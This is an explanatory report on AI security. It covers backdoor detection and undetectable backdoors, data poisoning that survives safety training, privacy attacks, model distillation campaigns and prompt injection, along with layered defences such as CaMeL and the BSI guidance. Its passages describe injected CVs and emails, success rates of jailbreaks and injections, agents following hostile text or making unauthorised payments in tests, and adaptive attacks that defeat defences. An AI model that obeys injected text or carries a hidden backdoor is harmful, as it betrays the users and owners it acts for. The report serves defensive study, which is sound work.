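Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that reliably makes the model misbehave. It depends on the real trigger having a form the search can find, and many versions look only for a fixed pattern. The method takes much more computing but was arguably the more successful one in the programme, especially as the models grew.

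Both methods can raise false alarms because clean models develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors. If most cows in a classifier's training images stand on grass, the classifier may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and note that attackers may be able to exploit them too, so a false alarm about sabotage can still point to a real flaw.

The detectors also tended to fit the models they were developed on. Many were highly sensitive to settings such as how long a model had been trained, and moving a method from images to language took considerable work. One follow-up test examined weaker backdoors, which don't work every time but can still be useful to an attacker who gets many attempts. The testers scored each detector by the chance that it rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 1.0 is perfect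 and 0.5 is guessing. On question-answering models, the typical detector lost less than 0.05 when the backdoors were weaker. On large language models, four detectors that had scored 1.0 did worse by varying amounts, and the lowest score was about 0.5. The test on large language models included only 12 with weaker backdoors, too few to show how often a perfect score will fall that far.

Detection is easier once a defender knows the trigger. The testers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of backdoored language models to recognise when a backdoor was active. These scored 0.935 on average on the same scale. Because the training examples had to include the trigger, this method can help contain a known backdoor but is little use for finding a new one.

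Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods can't guarantee complete removal of a backdoor. In one study they describe, standard safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and training on adversarial inputs sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. In another, researchers poisoned 0.1% of a model's initial training data, and three of the four behaviours they tried to plant measurably survived later safety training.

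TrojAI did not cover models with more than 7 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or AI agents, so its results are not evidence that a clean scan of a current frontier model can be trusted. Reese and colleagues recommend combining scanners with carefully chosen data sources, checks on a model's origin, input filters and monitoring in use.

### Backdoors that no scan can detect

A better scanner won't solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe.

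Their more general result is that a dishonest trainer can give any model a backdoor that testers can't detect if they can only submit inputs and read outputs. The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create. To find an input that activates the backdoor, a tester would in effect have to forge a signature.

The other result is more troubling for auditors but applies to fewer models. For certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the training data and every parameter. The trainer can plant it while using exactly the algorithm and data the customer prescribed, by controlling only the random numbers used in training. This proof does not cover large language models in general.

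Both results concern a dishonest trainer, who has far more control than someone who slips documents into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this weaker attacker can't achieve the same secrecy if the model learns the secret rule for what counts as a trigger only from the labels of poisoned examples. If ordinary training can teach the model the rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with a similar set can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

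Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of rule that depended on a secret key, one learnable and one designed to be hard to learn. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded with the learnable kind, but neither did better than chance with the other.

The practical benefit is limited because the defender needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including some that contain the trigger. A defender who doesn't yet suspect a backdoor has no examples known to contain the trigger. Kaneko also treats detecting and removing a backdoor as separate problems from reconstructing its rule, and proves nothing about detection or removal.

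An owner might be able to disable a backdoor they can't detect by retraining or altering the model enough. Reese and colleagues cite Goldwasser's result as a reason to take this approach seriously, and TrojAI shifted towards it in its later years.

### What a signature proves

Provenance records and signatures instead address whether a data set or model is the one its publisher released. A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly gives a different value. Hashes are useful for large collections of web data, which publishers often distribute as lists of addresses. The content at an address can change after the list comes out, for example because the domain has a new owner. If the publisher also supplies a hash for each item, developers can discard any item that no longer matches its hash.

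A signature also identifies the publisher. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved this exact file. If nobody has stolen the secret key and the user has the right public key, a valid signature rules out replacement or alteration of the file between the publisher and the user.

A signature doesn't show that the model behaves well. A careful company could train a model on data that includes 250 poisoned documents, notice nothing, and sign the model in good faith. Ordinary software has the same problem in principle, but a reviewer can read its source code. Kressel and colleagues describe AI models as "essentially opaque" and write that most organisations acquire large language models with little or no means of judging the risk of running them.

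A detailed provenance record helps by listing the data, code and settings that went into a model, but it can't rule out the dishonest trainer in Goldwasser's second result, whose record of the data and algorithm could be truthful. An auditor would also need the random numbers used in training and evidence that the trainer generated them fairly. Vassilev and colleagues note that randomness makes training hard to verify with the methods used for cryptographic software, and they call protection against poisoned models from suppliers a critical open problem.

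They therefore suggest treating a model as an untrusted component and limiting the harm its outputs can do. An employer might let a purchased résumé screener recommend candidates but not reject anyone automatically. A backdoor could still distort the recommendations, but someone would have a chance to notice.

### Differential privacy and its bound on membership inference

A model that nobody has tampered with can still leak its training data. Neural networks tend to memorise some of their training examples, and Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that for some tasks a model can't be highly accurate without doing so. Differential privacy, one of the candidate controls in NIST's outline, sets a numerical limit on how much a model may reveal about one record.

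The definition compares two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one extra record. Training involves randomness, so each data set could lead to many different models. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The parameter ε, the "privacy budget", limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. The parameter δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. Smaller values of both give more privacy.

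This definition leads directly to a bound on membership inference. Suppose an attacker examines the model and decides whether a person's record was in the training data. Let S be all the models that would make the attacker answer yes. The left side is then the true-positive rate, the chance of a yes when the record was there. The probability on the right is the false-positive rate, the chance of a yes when it wasn't. So

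true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

An attacker who wants to make confident accusations needs a low false-positive rate. The table sets it at 0.1% and treats δ as negligible.

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 403 | 40% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

For ε = 8, the formula gives 298%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. The figure in the table comes from applying the definition to the attacker's "no" answers instead, and that limit is hardly tighter. In theory, a model trained with ε = 8 has almost no protection against this attack.

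Suppose an attacker is trying to distinguish 10,000 people whose applications were used to train the résumé screener from 10,000 outsiders. With ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly names 10 outsiders can correctly name at most about 27 of the people in the training data, even if the attacker has the model's parameters and knows every other record.

The guarantee weakens when several records belong to one person. If someone applied three times, their effective ε is 3, and the highest true-positive rate rises from 0.27% to about 2%. Retraining on the same records also weakens the guarantee. Under the simplest accounting method, which adds the ε values, four yearly models with ε = 1 each have a total ε of 4.

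DP-SGD, the most common way to train a model with differential privacy, limits how far any one example can move the parameters at each step and adds random noise. These changes usually make the model less accurate, so organisations often accept a large ε, which weakens the privacy guarantee. Vassilev and colleagues report that the 2020 US Census release used ε = 19.61. At that value, e^ε is about 330 million. The simple bound, which limits an attack's true-positive rate to e^ε times its false-positive rate, is then useless unless the false-positive rate is below about three in a billion.

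Differential privacy also limits the effect of a single poisoned record, and researchers have proposed it as a defence against targeted poisoning. But for a group of records, ε grows with the group's size. If ε = 1 for each record, the factor for 250 records is e^250, so the guarantee gives no useful protection against an attack on the scale that Souly and colleagues tested. Differential privacy also does not hide facts about the training set as a whole, such as the proportion of applicants from one region.

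### What privacy audits add

A model with a large ε doesn't necessarily leak badly. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the mathematical analysis usually covers the worst case and often overstates what an attacker can learn, while the actual level of privacy is hard to estimate. They recommend also auditing the training method. Auditors attack the model, often after adding "canaries" (artificial records that are easy to recognise) to the training data, and measure how well they can tell which canaries the model was trained on.

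Auditors can use the same bound to calculate a minimum for ε from the result. If they find 2% of the canaries in the training data at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, then e^ε must be at least 20 and ε at least about 3, before allowing for sampling error. A developer who had claimed ε = 1 would have made a mistake in the analysis or the software.

An audit can disprove a privacy claim but can't confirm it, because a better attack might find more leakage. Strong canaries may also reveal more than an attack on ordinary records, so a low result from a weak audit is poor evidence that a model trained with ε = 8 is safe. It still gives the owner some information, while the mathematical bound at that ε gives almost none.

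### Copying a model through its answers

Differential privacy protects the training records, not the model. In model extraction, someone with ordinary access submits queries and uses the answers to build a copy of the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite results showing that exact extraction is impossible, and that even finding a functionally equivalent model takes too much computation to be practical. The owner can't rely much on these results, because a competitor may be satisfied with a model that performs similarly on the most valuable tasks. An attacker can also use a copy to prepare other attacks that require knowledge of the original.

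Owners can limit queries, look for suspicious patterns in them, and reduce the detail in each answer. For example, a classifier can return a label without a score. A language model's text is the product, so its owner can withhold only extras such as the model's reasoning. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around these measures.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but it can also be used to copy other developers' models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying American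 models in this way without permission. According to the agencies, the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

Limits on individual accounts are weak against an operation of this size. Just Security, a website on national security law and policy, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which three of these companies used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could also reach. A limit low enough to stop the campaign might have made the service much less useful to everyone else.

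The agencies therefore recommend looking for patterns across accounts. According to the security news site CyberInsider, the warning signs include business-scale traffic on consumer subscriptions, new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, round-the-clock activity, and accounts that appear to act together. To connect the accounts, a provider must see enough of their traffic, but the NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies deliberately spread their requests over several providers and platforms, including resellers that obscure who the user is. Each provider may see only a small, fairly ordinary part of the traffic.

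*US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the agencies also want providers to subtly alter their responses, without telling the user, when they are highly confident that a request is part of malicious distillation. A user whose account is blocked will know it and can open another. Slightly worse answers might spoil the training data for the copy without alerting anyone.

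The companies may still notice such countermeasures, since the NSA, CISA and FBI describe systems that check the quality of answers to detect them. CyberInsider also reports that MiniMax redirected its activity to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, so a defence that takes days to adjust could miss much of the copying.

Providers may also suspect the wrong customers, because distillation works the same way whether or not the provider has allowed it. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), President Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios defended "legitimate AI distillation" while condemning large-scale, covert copying of proprietary technology. That distinction depends on permission, scale and concealment, and a single request may reveal none of them. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and not know to complain. Independent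 security testers are especially exposed, since they may open new accounts and send many automated queries. If a provider secretly altered its answers to them, their results would not describe the service other customers use.

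## What protects a language-model application from hostile text?

Clean training data and an untampered model don't stop prompt injection, because the hostile text arrives later, for example in a stranger's message to the email assistant. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that prompt injection kept first place in the OWASP Foundation's latest list of risks to language-model applications. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* describes two demonstrations. In one, Google's Gemini leaked data after processing a manipulated calendar entry. In the other, instructions hidden in an email compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research tool.

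### One stream of text

Before prompt injection, the best-known injection flaw affected databases. Websites send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a careless programmer pastes a visitor's text into a command, the database may execute part of that text. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the programmer sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

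In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a warning to security staff who expect to fix prompt injection in much the same way as SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. A language model receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, with nothing to mark which tokens are instructions and which are data. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a language model to score CVs. An applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and the model follows it instead of only assessing the document.

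David C concludes that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He bases this on how today's models work and doesn't present it as a proof. An earlier warning from the German agency BSI, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), similarly called the problem an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", an old term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who has none. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. For the email assistant, this means asking what would happen if any stranger could send mail from the owner's account and open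 the owner's files.

He also fears that attacks on language models will follow the same course as SQL injection, now that developers are building the models into most kinds of application. SQL injection was public knowledge in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had dealt with the flaw. Better defaults followed a decade of breaches.

### Teaching models and filters to recognise hostile text

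Some controls are meant to make the model, or a filter in front of it, recognise hostile text. Others restrict what the application can do, in case recognition fails.

A model's ability to recognize hostile text starts in training, where developers teach it to prioritize instructions from the application's builder and user over anything in the data that resembles an instruction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on a model it released in September, describes adversarial training with GPT-Red, an automated attacker. The training is also meant to preserve the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks. As with image classifiers, resistance to one attacker doesn't prove resistance to others.

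An application's builder usually can't retrain the model but can mark the untrusted text, for example by enclosing each incoming email in tags. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking made injection harder. Marking takes little effort and is worth doing, but the tags are only more tokens in the same stream. The model has learned to respect them, but it can still follow instructions in the text they enclose.

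Detectors screen the text entering a model or the answers and actions it produces. Many are themselves language models. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), detectors make attacks harder because the attacker has to deceive both the main model and the detector, but they are heuristic and can't guarantee to stop every attack. David C is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because no list can cover every way of expressing an instruction. He tells buyers to distrust any vendor who claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer vendors who can explain how their product reduces the risk. In 2025, twelve published defences did badly once testers adapted their attacks to them.

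### How often injections still succeed

Model developers published a lot of data on this in 2026. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded or, where testers made several attempts, the chance of at least one success. Gray Swan is a security firm that tests AI systems by attacking them.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
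| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per query | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average per query | 0.21% | OpenAI |
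| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have become much better at resisting hostile text. On OpenAI's own test, the success rate of indirect attacks fell about eighteenfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the builder's instructions, already rarely succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI reports 0.01% for Astra. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes further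 gains in the company's next models.

OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so Astra's 0.21% partly measures how well the model learned to resist that particular attacker. The Gray Swan test is a better guide to unfamiliar attacks because it used 1,810 attacks selected from outside contests. Its 8.5% is the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario, so it can't be compared directly with a rate per query. The Gray Swan rows also don't reliably rank the two companies, which may have tested on different selections of attacks.

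The setting matters at least as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in a constrained coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Anthropic's added safeguards lowered the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts by about 21 percentage points, but it remained above half. Someone choosing a model for the email assistant needs the result for email, and a vendor's best number may come from a different use. Even a test in which no attack succeeds can miss vulnerabilities. If 2% of browser scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include none of them about 7% of the time.

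OpenAI also tested whether agents follow instructions from outside their task. An agent with a browsing job could reach a simulated message board full of text urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. The older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. The testers had repeatedly revised the scenario to provoke failures, so GPT-5.6 Sol would fail less often in ordinary use.

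These results give some reason to be less pessimistic about recognition. A failure in every few hundred attacks may be tolerable for an assistant that only sorts newsletters. But the results don't supply the missing boundary between instructions and data, which a parameterised database query enforces for every possible text. Where one successful injection could empty an account or leak a client's files, the owner still needs controls that work after an injection succeeds.

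### Limits on what the application can do

David C would put most of the effort into deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary code that limits what the system can do, whatever the model produces. Least privilege is the oldest of these. In NIST's draft overlay, it mostly concerns accounts and training pipelines. For an agent, it also covers tools, the functions through which a model can send a message, open a file or make a payment.

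A simple rule came out of a discussion between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A stranger who writes to an email assistant's owner has no right to search the inbox or send mail in the owner's name, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while it reads the stranger's message. The rule is easy to check, but it severely limits the assistant. After reading one outside email, the assistant could no longer reply to it, look up a related file or add a meeting to the calendar, which are the jobs people want it for.

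Fixed permissions sacrifice less functionality. The application's code can restrict outgoing mail to people in the address book, make the calendar read-only, or cap a payment. The model can't change these limits because the code enforces them outside the model. But someone has to choose them in advance, and a limit that suits most tasks will occasionally block a legitimate one.

An owner can also require human approval for certain actions, and how the requirement is built matters. OpenAI uses a confirmation policy to instruct its agents when to pause and ask, for example before a purchase. The company tested this in simulated office work, where the danger came more from ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions than from hostile text. The policy cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Unauthorised transactions still occurred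 in 4.3% of Astra's cases with the policy in place.

A confirmation policy of this kind is a set of instructions to a model, so it works only if the model follows them. If the application's own code holds every payment until the owner presses a button, the protection depends on the owner's attention rather than on the model. A person who approves fifty actions a day will probably stop reading the requests, and an approval means little if the screen shows only the model's summary of what it is about to do. The code should display the actual recipient, amount and attachment.

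Monitoring catches some of what the limits let through. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full inputs and outputs. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so repeated failed tool calls may be an early sign.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Several designs try to keep an agent useful without letting hostile text steer it. In Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never receives untrusted content. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that content and returns its results as named variables. The privileged model can pass a variable along, for example to show the user a summary of a web page, without reading its contents. Another pattern, context minimisation, removes text from the model's input once the application no longer needs it, so that hostile text can influence fewer later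 steps.

The dual pattern protects the choice of actions, but *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on this work, explains that an attacker may still manipulate the data used in a correctly chosen action. For example, if the plan is to send a document to an address found in an email, whoever wrote the email chooses the address.

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, closes that gap. Suppose the owner asks the email assistant to send the accountant the amount due on the plumber's latest invoice.

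1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the plumber's latest message, extract the amount, look up the accountant in the address book, send the amount there.
2. A piece of conventional software, the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools. When it reaches the invoice, it passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns an amount.
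3. The interpreter attaches "capabilities" to every value. These are labels that record where the value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for sending mail could refuse any address that came out of a message, or any recipient who isn't among the permitted readers of the contents.

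Hostile text in the invoice can change the amount, because the quarantined model reads the invoice. It can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the invoice. It can't redirect the mail either, because the address comes from the address book. CaMeL also blocks any call that a policy forbids. These protections don't depend on recognising the hostile text, so wording an attack more cleverly doesn't help it get past them. In that respect CaMeL is more like formal verification than a detector.

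The guarantee depends on assumptions that an assessor can examine one by one. The owner's request must be trustworthy. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's plan as coming from a "trusted user query", so the guarantee does not cover a request into which the owner has pasted a stranger's text. The interpreter must be free of relevant errors and must label data correctly. The policies must also express what the owner wants, because CaMeL enforces whatever policy it is given, even one that lets any document go to any address.

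Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks while some of the data contains injected instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all attacks at "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that it is substantially more secure than three simpler defences: choosing the permitted tools before the agent reads any data, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text. The paper describes the loss of usefulness as "comparatively modest" and says it should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

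A benchmark average can hide which requests CaMeL handles badly. The design suits requests that can be planned without seeing the data, but it works very badly for one such as "do whatever my manager's last email asks", because the right steps are in the email. An owner considering CaMeL can check how well it fits by listing the twenty or so things people actually ask the assistant to do and counting how many can be planned in advance.

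Another difficulty is that CaMeL checks each policy only when the program reaches the relevant call, so it may refuse the fourth step after the first three have taken effect. *CaMeLoT* adds static verification, in which software checks the program before it runs. It states the requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for claims about the order of events. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends the design to systems of several agents, where injected text can reach both the agent that queries a database and the one that coordinates the work. Each agent receives the text as tool output, so CaMeL treats it as untrusted in both places.

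### The BSI guide and its baseline

Few organisations will build an interpreter. BSI's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice* (November 2025) is for developers and IT managers who run an existing model such as GPT. BSI uses "evasion" for any attack on a language model in operation, including indirect prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's own restrictions). NIST gives prompt injection and evasion separate identifiers, so a reader of BSI's guide who looks up "evasion" in NIST's index will find the wrong entry.

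Hussain's *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, a summary by a cloud company, sorts the countermeasures into four levels. The last column of the table is an assessment of what each level contributes once the model has followed hostile text.

| Level | Countermeasures | Use after the model has been fooled |
|---|---|---|
| System and model | Filters before and after the model; structured prompts and markers that separate instructions from data; training for resistance | Little, apart from filters on the output |
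| Data and execution | Sandboxing, which isolates processes from one another; least privilege | Limits what the attack can reach |
| External interaction | Design patterns such as dual LLM, and plan-then-execute, which breaks a task into steps that can be verified; as few permitted actions as possible | Limits what the attack can do |
| Organisation and management | Labels on generated data; a traceable basis for decisions; a process for incidents | Helps people notice and respond |

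Paganini (2025), in *Germany's BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, also lists explicit user confirmation before the system executes an action. He quotes BSI's announcement that the measures can "make attacks more difficult or reduce potential damage". An owner who adopts only filters and structured prompts makes attacks more difficult but does not reduce the potential damage.

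BSI suggests starting with a baseline of measures, and Hussain names three of them. The first is to limit the actions the model can trigger to those the task needs, which BSI calls "Model Action Privilege Minimization". The second is to label what the model generates and keep the reasons for its decisions traceable. The third is to use structured prompts to separate the builder's instructions from the user's data. For the email assistant, the baseline might mean removing the tool that deletes mail, marking every draft as machine-written with a link to the messages it draws on, and putting each incoming message in its own labelled field.

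These three measures are a sensible choice for a small team because they are cheap and don't require access to the model's parameters. Only the limit on actions still constrains an attacker who has got past the model, so a team that can afford only one measure should choose that. Labels help a person trace a bad draft to the message that caused it, provided somebody looks.

The guide gives more evidence that its countermeasures are available than that they work. BSI compiled them from public sources, and a text reproduced in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026) explains that BSI checked whether each one already exists in a tool or software library. An owner can therefore expect to find a working implementation, but can't tell from this check how many attacks it will stop. BSI says that the list isn't exhaustive and that the value of a measure depends strongly on the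 individual case. The Decoder quotes BSI as saying there is "no single bullet proof solution".

### Misuse inside the limits

Restrictions on an application limit the damage an injection can do, but they don't prevent misuse within those limits. In the invoice example, hostile text could make the assistant send the accountant the wrong amount. Every policy would return "allow", the email would go to the right person, and the task would look ordinary in the log. A stranger's message could also distort the assistant's summary of it. Rules about tools don't address this, because the owner asked for the summary.

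The harm that hostile text can still cause depends on the permissions the application needs for its job. An assistant that pays bills needs permission to make payments, and a cap of £500 still permits a false payment of £499. A list of approved payees limits the attacker further, but someone must then add each new supplier by hand. Restrictions like these make the application less convenient but reduce the worst possible harm, which the owner can at least work out from the permissions without guessing how good the next attack will be.

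David C's recruiting example is harder. A model that reads a CV and returns a score has no tools to take away, and the harm lies in the score itself. The employer can still limit the harm by giving the model each CV in a separate session, so that an applicant's hidden instruction can affect only that applicant's result. The employer can also have the model extract facts, such as qualifications and years of experience, and leave the scoring to ordinary code. Hostile text might still corrupt the extracted facts, but a recruiter can check them against the CV in a minute, which isn't possible with a bare score. Some risk remains, and David C advises that if a system's security can't tolerate it, the task may not suit a language model.

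## Why do defences that passed their tests fail later?

Many published defences did well in their designers' tests, which used existing attacks, and then failed when other researchers designed attacks specifically to defeat them.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

In a fixed test, testers collect attacks in advance, run them against the defended system and count how many succeed. This is cheap, anyone can repeat it, and it allows a fair comparison between systems. But the attacks usually predate the defence, so nobody designed them to get past it. In adaptive testing, the testers know how the defence works and keep changing their attacks until one succeeds or they run out of time or money. The result depends partly on the testers' skill and persistence, so it is harder to compare with other results.

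Most evaluations of AI agents still use a fixed attack strategy, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) concludes that testing jailbreak defences with a fixed set of prompts shows about three times as much protection as they provide against an attacker with ten attempts. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests got past a model, with and without a defence that hardens the prompt and then checks the answer.

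| Attacker | No defence | Layered defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of prompts | 33 | 11 |
| Attacker who never sees the model's replies | 70 | 41 |
| Adaptive attacker | 72 | 48 |

Of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, the defence stopped two-thirds when the prompts were fixed but only one-third when the attacker adapted. An owner who expected 11% of attacks to succeed could be facing 48%. Most of that gap remains when the attacker never sees a reply, so learning from the replies can't be the main cause. The main cause is probably the extra attempts, in which case limiting attempts would help more than hiding the replies.

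A defence can also pass a fixed test because the test is too easy. The researchers set aside two well-known collections of harmful prompts for this reason. Attacks from them succeeded against undefended models only 0.7% and 2.2% of the time, so a defence that did nothing would have scored about 99% and 98%.

### The record since 2017

In 2017 two researchers showed that adaptive attackers could evade all ten detection methods they examined. The same two and a colleague then studied nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and got past seven. A 2020 study examined thirteen more defences and broke them all. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which summarises this history, describes a "persistent cycle" of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty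 peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

Even a standard set of attacks can show that a defence's original test result was too optimistic. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes how AutoAttack's developers used their standard set to re-test more than 50 defended models. They found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

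Defences for language models have followed the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that most of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection failed once testers adapted their attacks to them.

These counts don't measure the chance that the next defence will fail, because researchers chose which defences to examine and had little reason to publish attacks that didn't work. Survival is also weak evidence that a defence is secure, since it may never have been seriously attacked. Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers in the field don't consider breaking a single defence a research contribution, so published attacks tend to target eight or more at once.

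The main lesson of the 2018 study is that an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. The seven defences made it harder to find inputs that fool the model, but those inputs still existed. The designers may not have intended this. *Auto-ART* cites later work in which a well-established form of adversarial training had the same problem under certain settings, such as particular batch sizes and learning rates.

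### Rules for testing a defence

Carlini and other researchers turned these lessons into a checklist in 2019. As *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises it, testers should adapt their attacks to the defence, use several different kinds of attack, and check that each attack has converged, meaning further effort no longer improves it. AutoAttack became popular because it covers the last two points automatically. But its attacks are fixed, so it is better at exposing weak defences than at confirming that a defence is strong.

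Testers should also know what a determined attacker could find out. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several defences had high success rates when the attacker had no access to them. When the attacker had full access, robustness fell to nearly 0% for defences that treat the same input the same way every time. Defences that add randomness kept high scores, but the paper treats those scores as loose upper limits, because randomness can obstruct the testers' search for successful attacks. Testers also need to repeat each trial of a randomised defence, because an attacker can try again.

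A test report should include how often the defence wrongly flags or refuses legitimate use. A defence that stops 95% of attacks but also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour is impractical, and the survey of agent security found that most published evaluations leave out the rate of false alarms. In the jailbreak experiments, the defences that gave more protection also refused more harmless requests. For every percentage point of harmless requests wrongly refused, a simple reminder to the model reduced successful attacks by 11.7 points, marking the prompt's text reduced them by 6.3, and the layered defence by 2.9. The layered defence still gave the most protection overall, so an owner has to decide whether the last few points of protection are worth the extra refusals.

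Vassilev and colleagues want researchers to try to break their own defences before publishing them, and to measure accuracy, robustness and other properties together. They acknowledge that this takes time and makes defences harder to compare, because one may be more accurate and another more robust. They also warn that an evaluation describes a model at a particular moment, because new attacks may appear and the model may change.

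One common change is quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on a phone or a cheaper server. The lost precision can make the model less robust. A company that tests a model only before quantizing it has not tested the version its customers use.

These rules also apply to controls outside the model, including CaMeL, which plans an agent's actions before the agent reads untrusted text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing such systems against an attacker who knows the security policy. Testers report how many attacks succeed, how much useful work the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much computing the monitoring adds. As of June, according to the paper, it was unknown whether these controls would withstand strong adaptive attacks.

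### What a clean result shows

Even a careful test covers a limited number of attempts. Suppose testers send 300 hostile messages to the email assistant's filter and none gets through. If the filter's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make it even less likely. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

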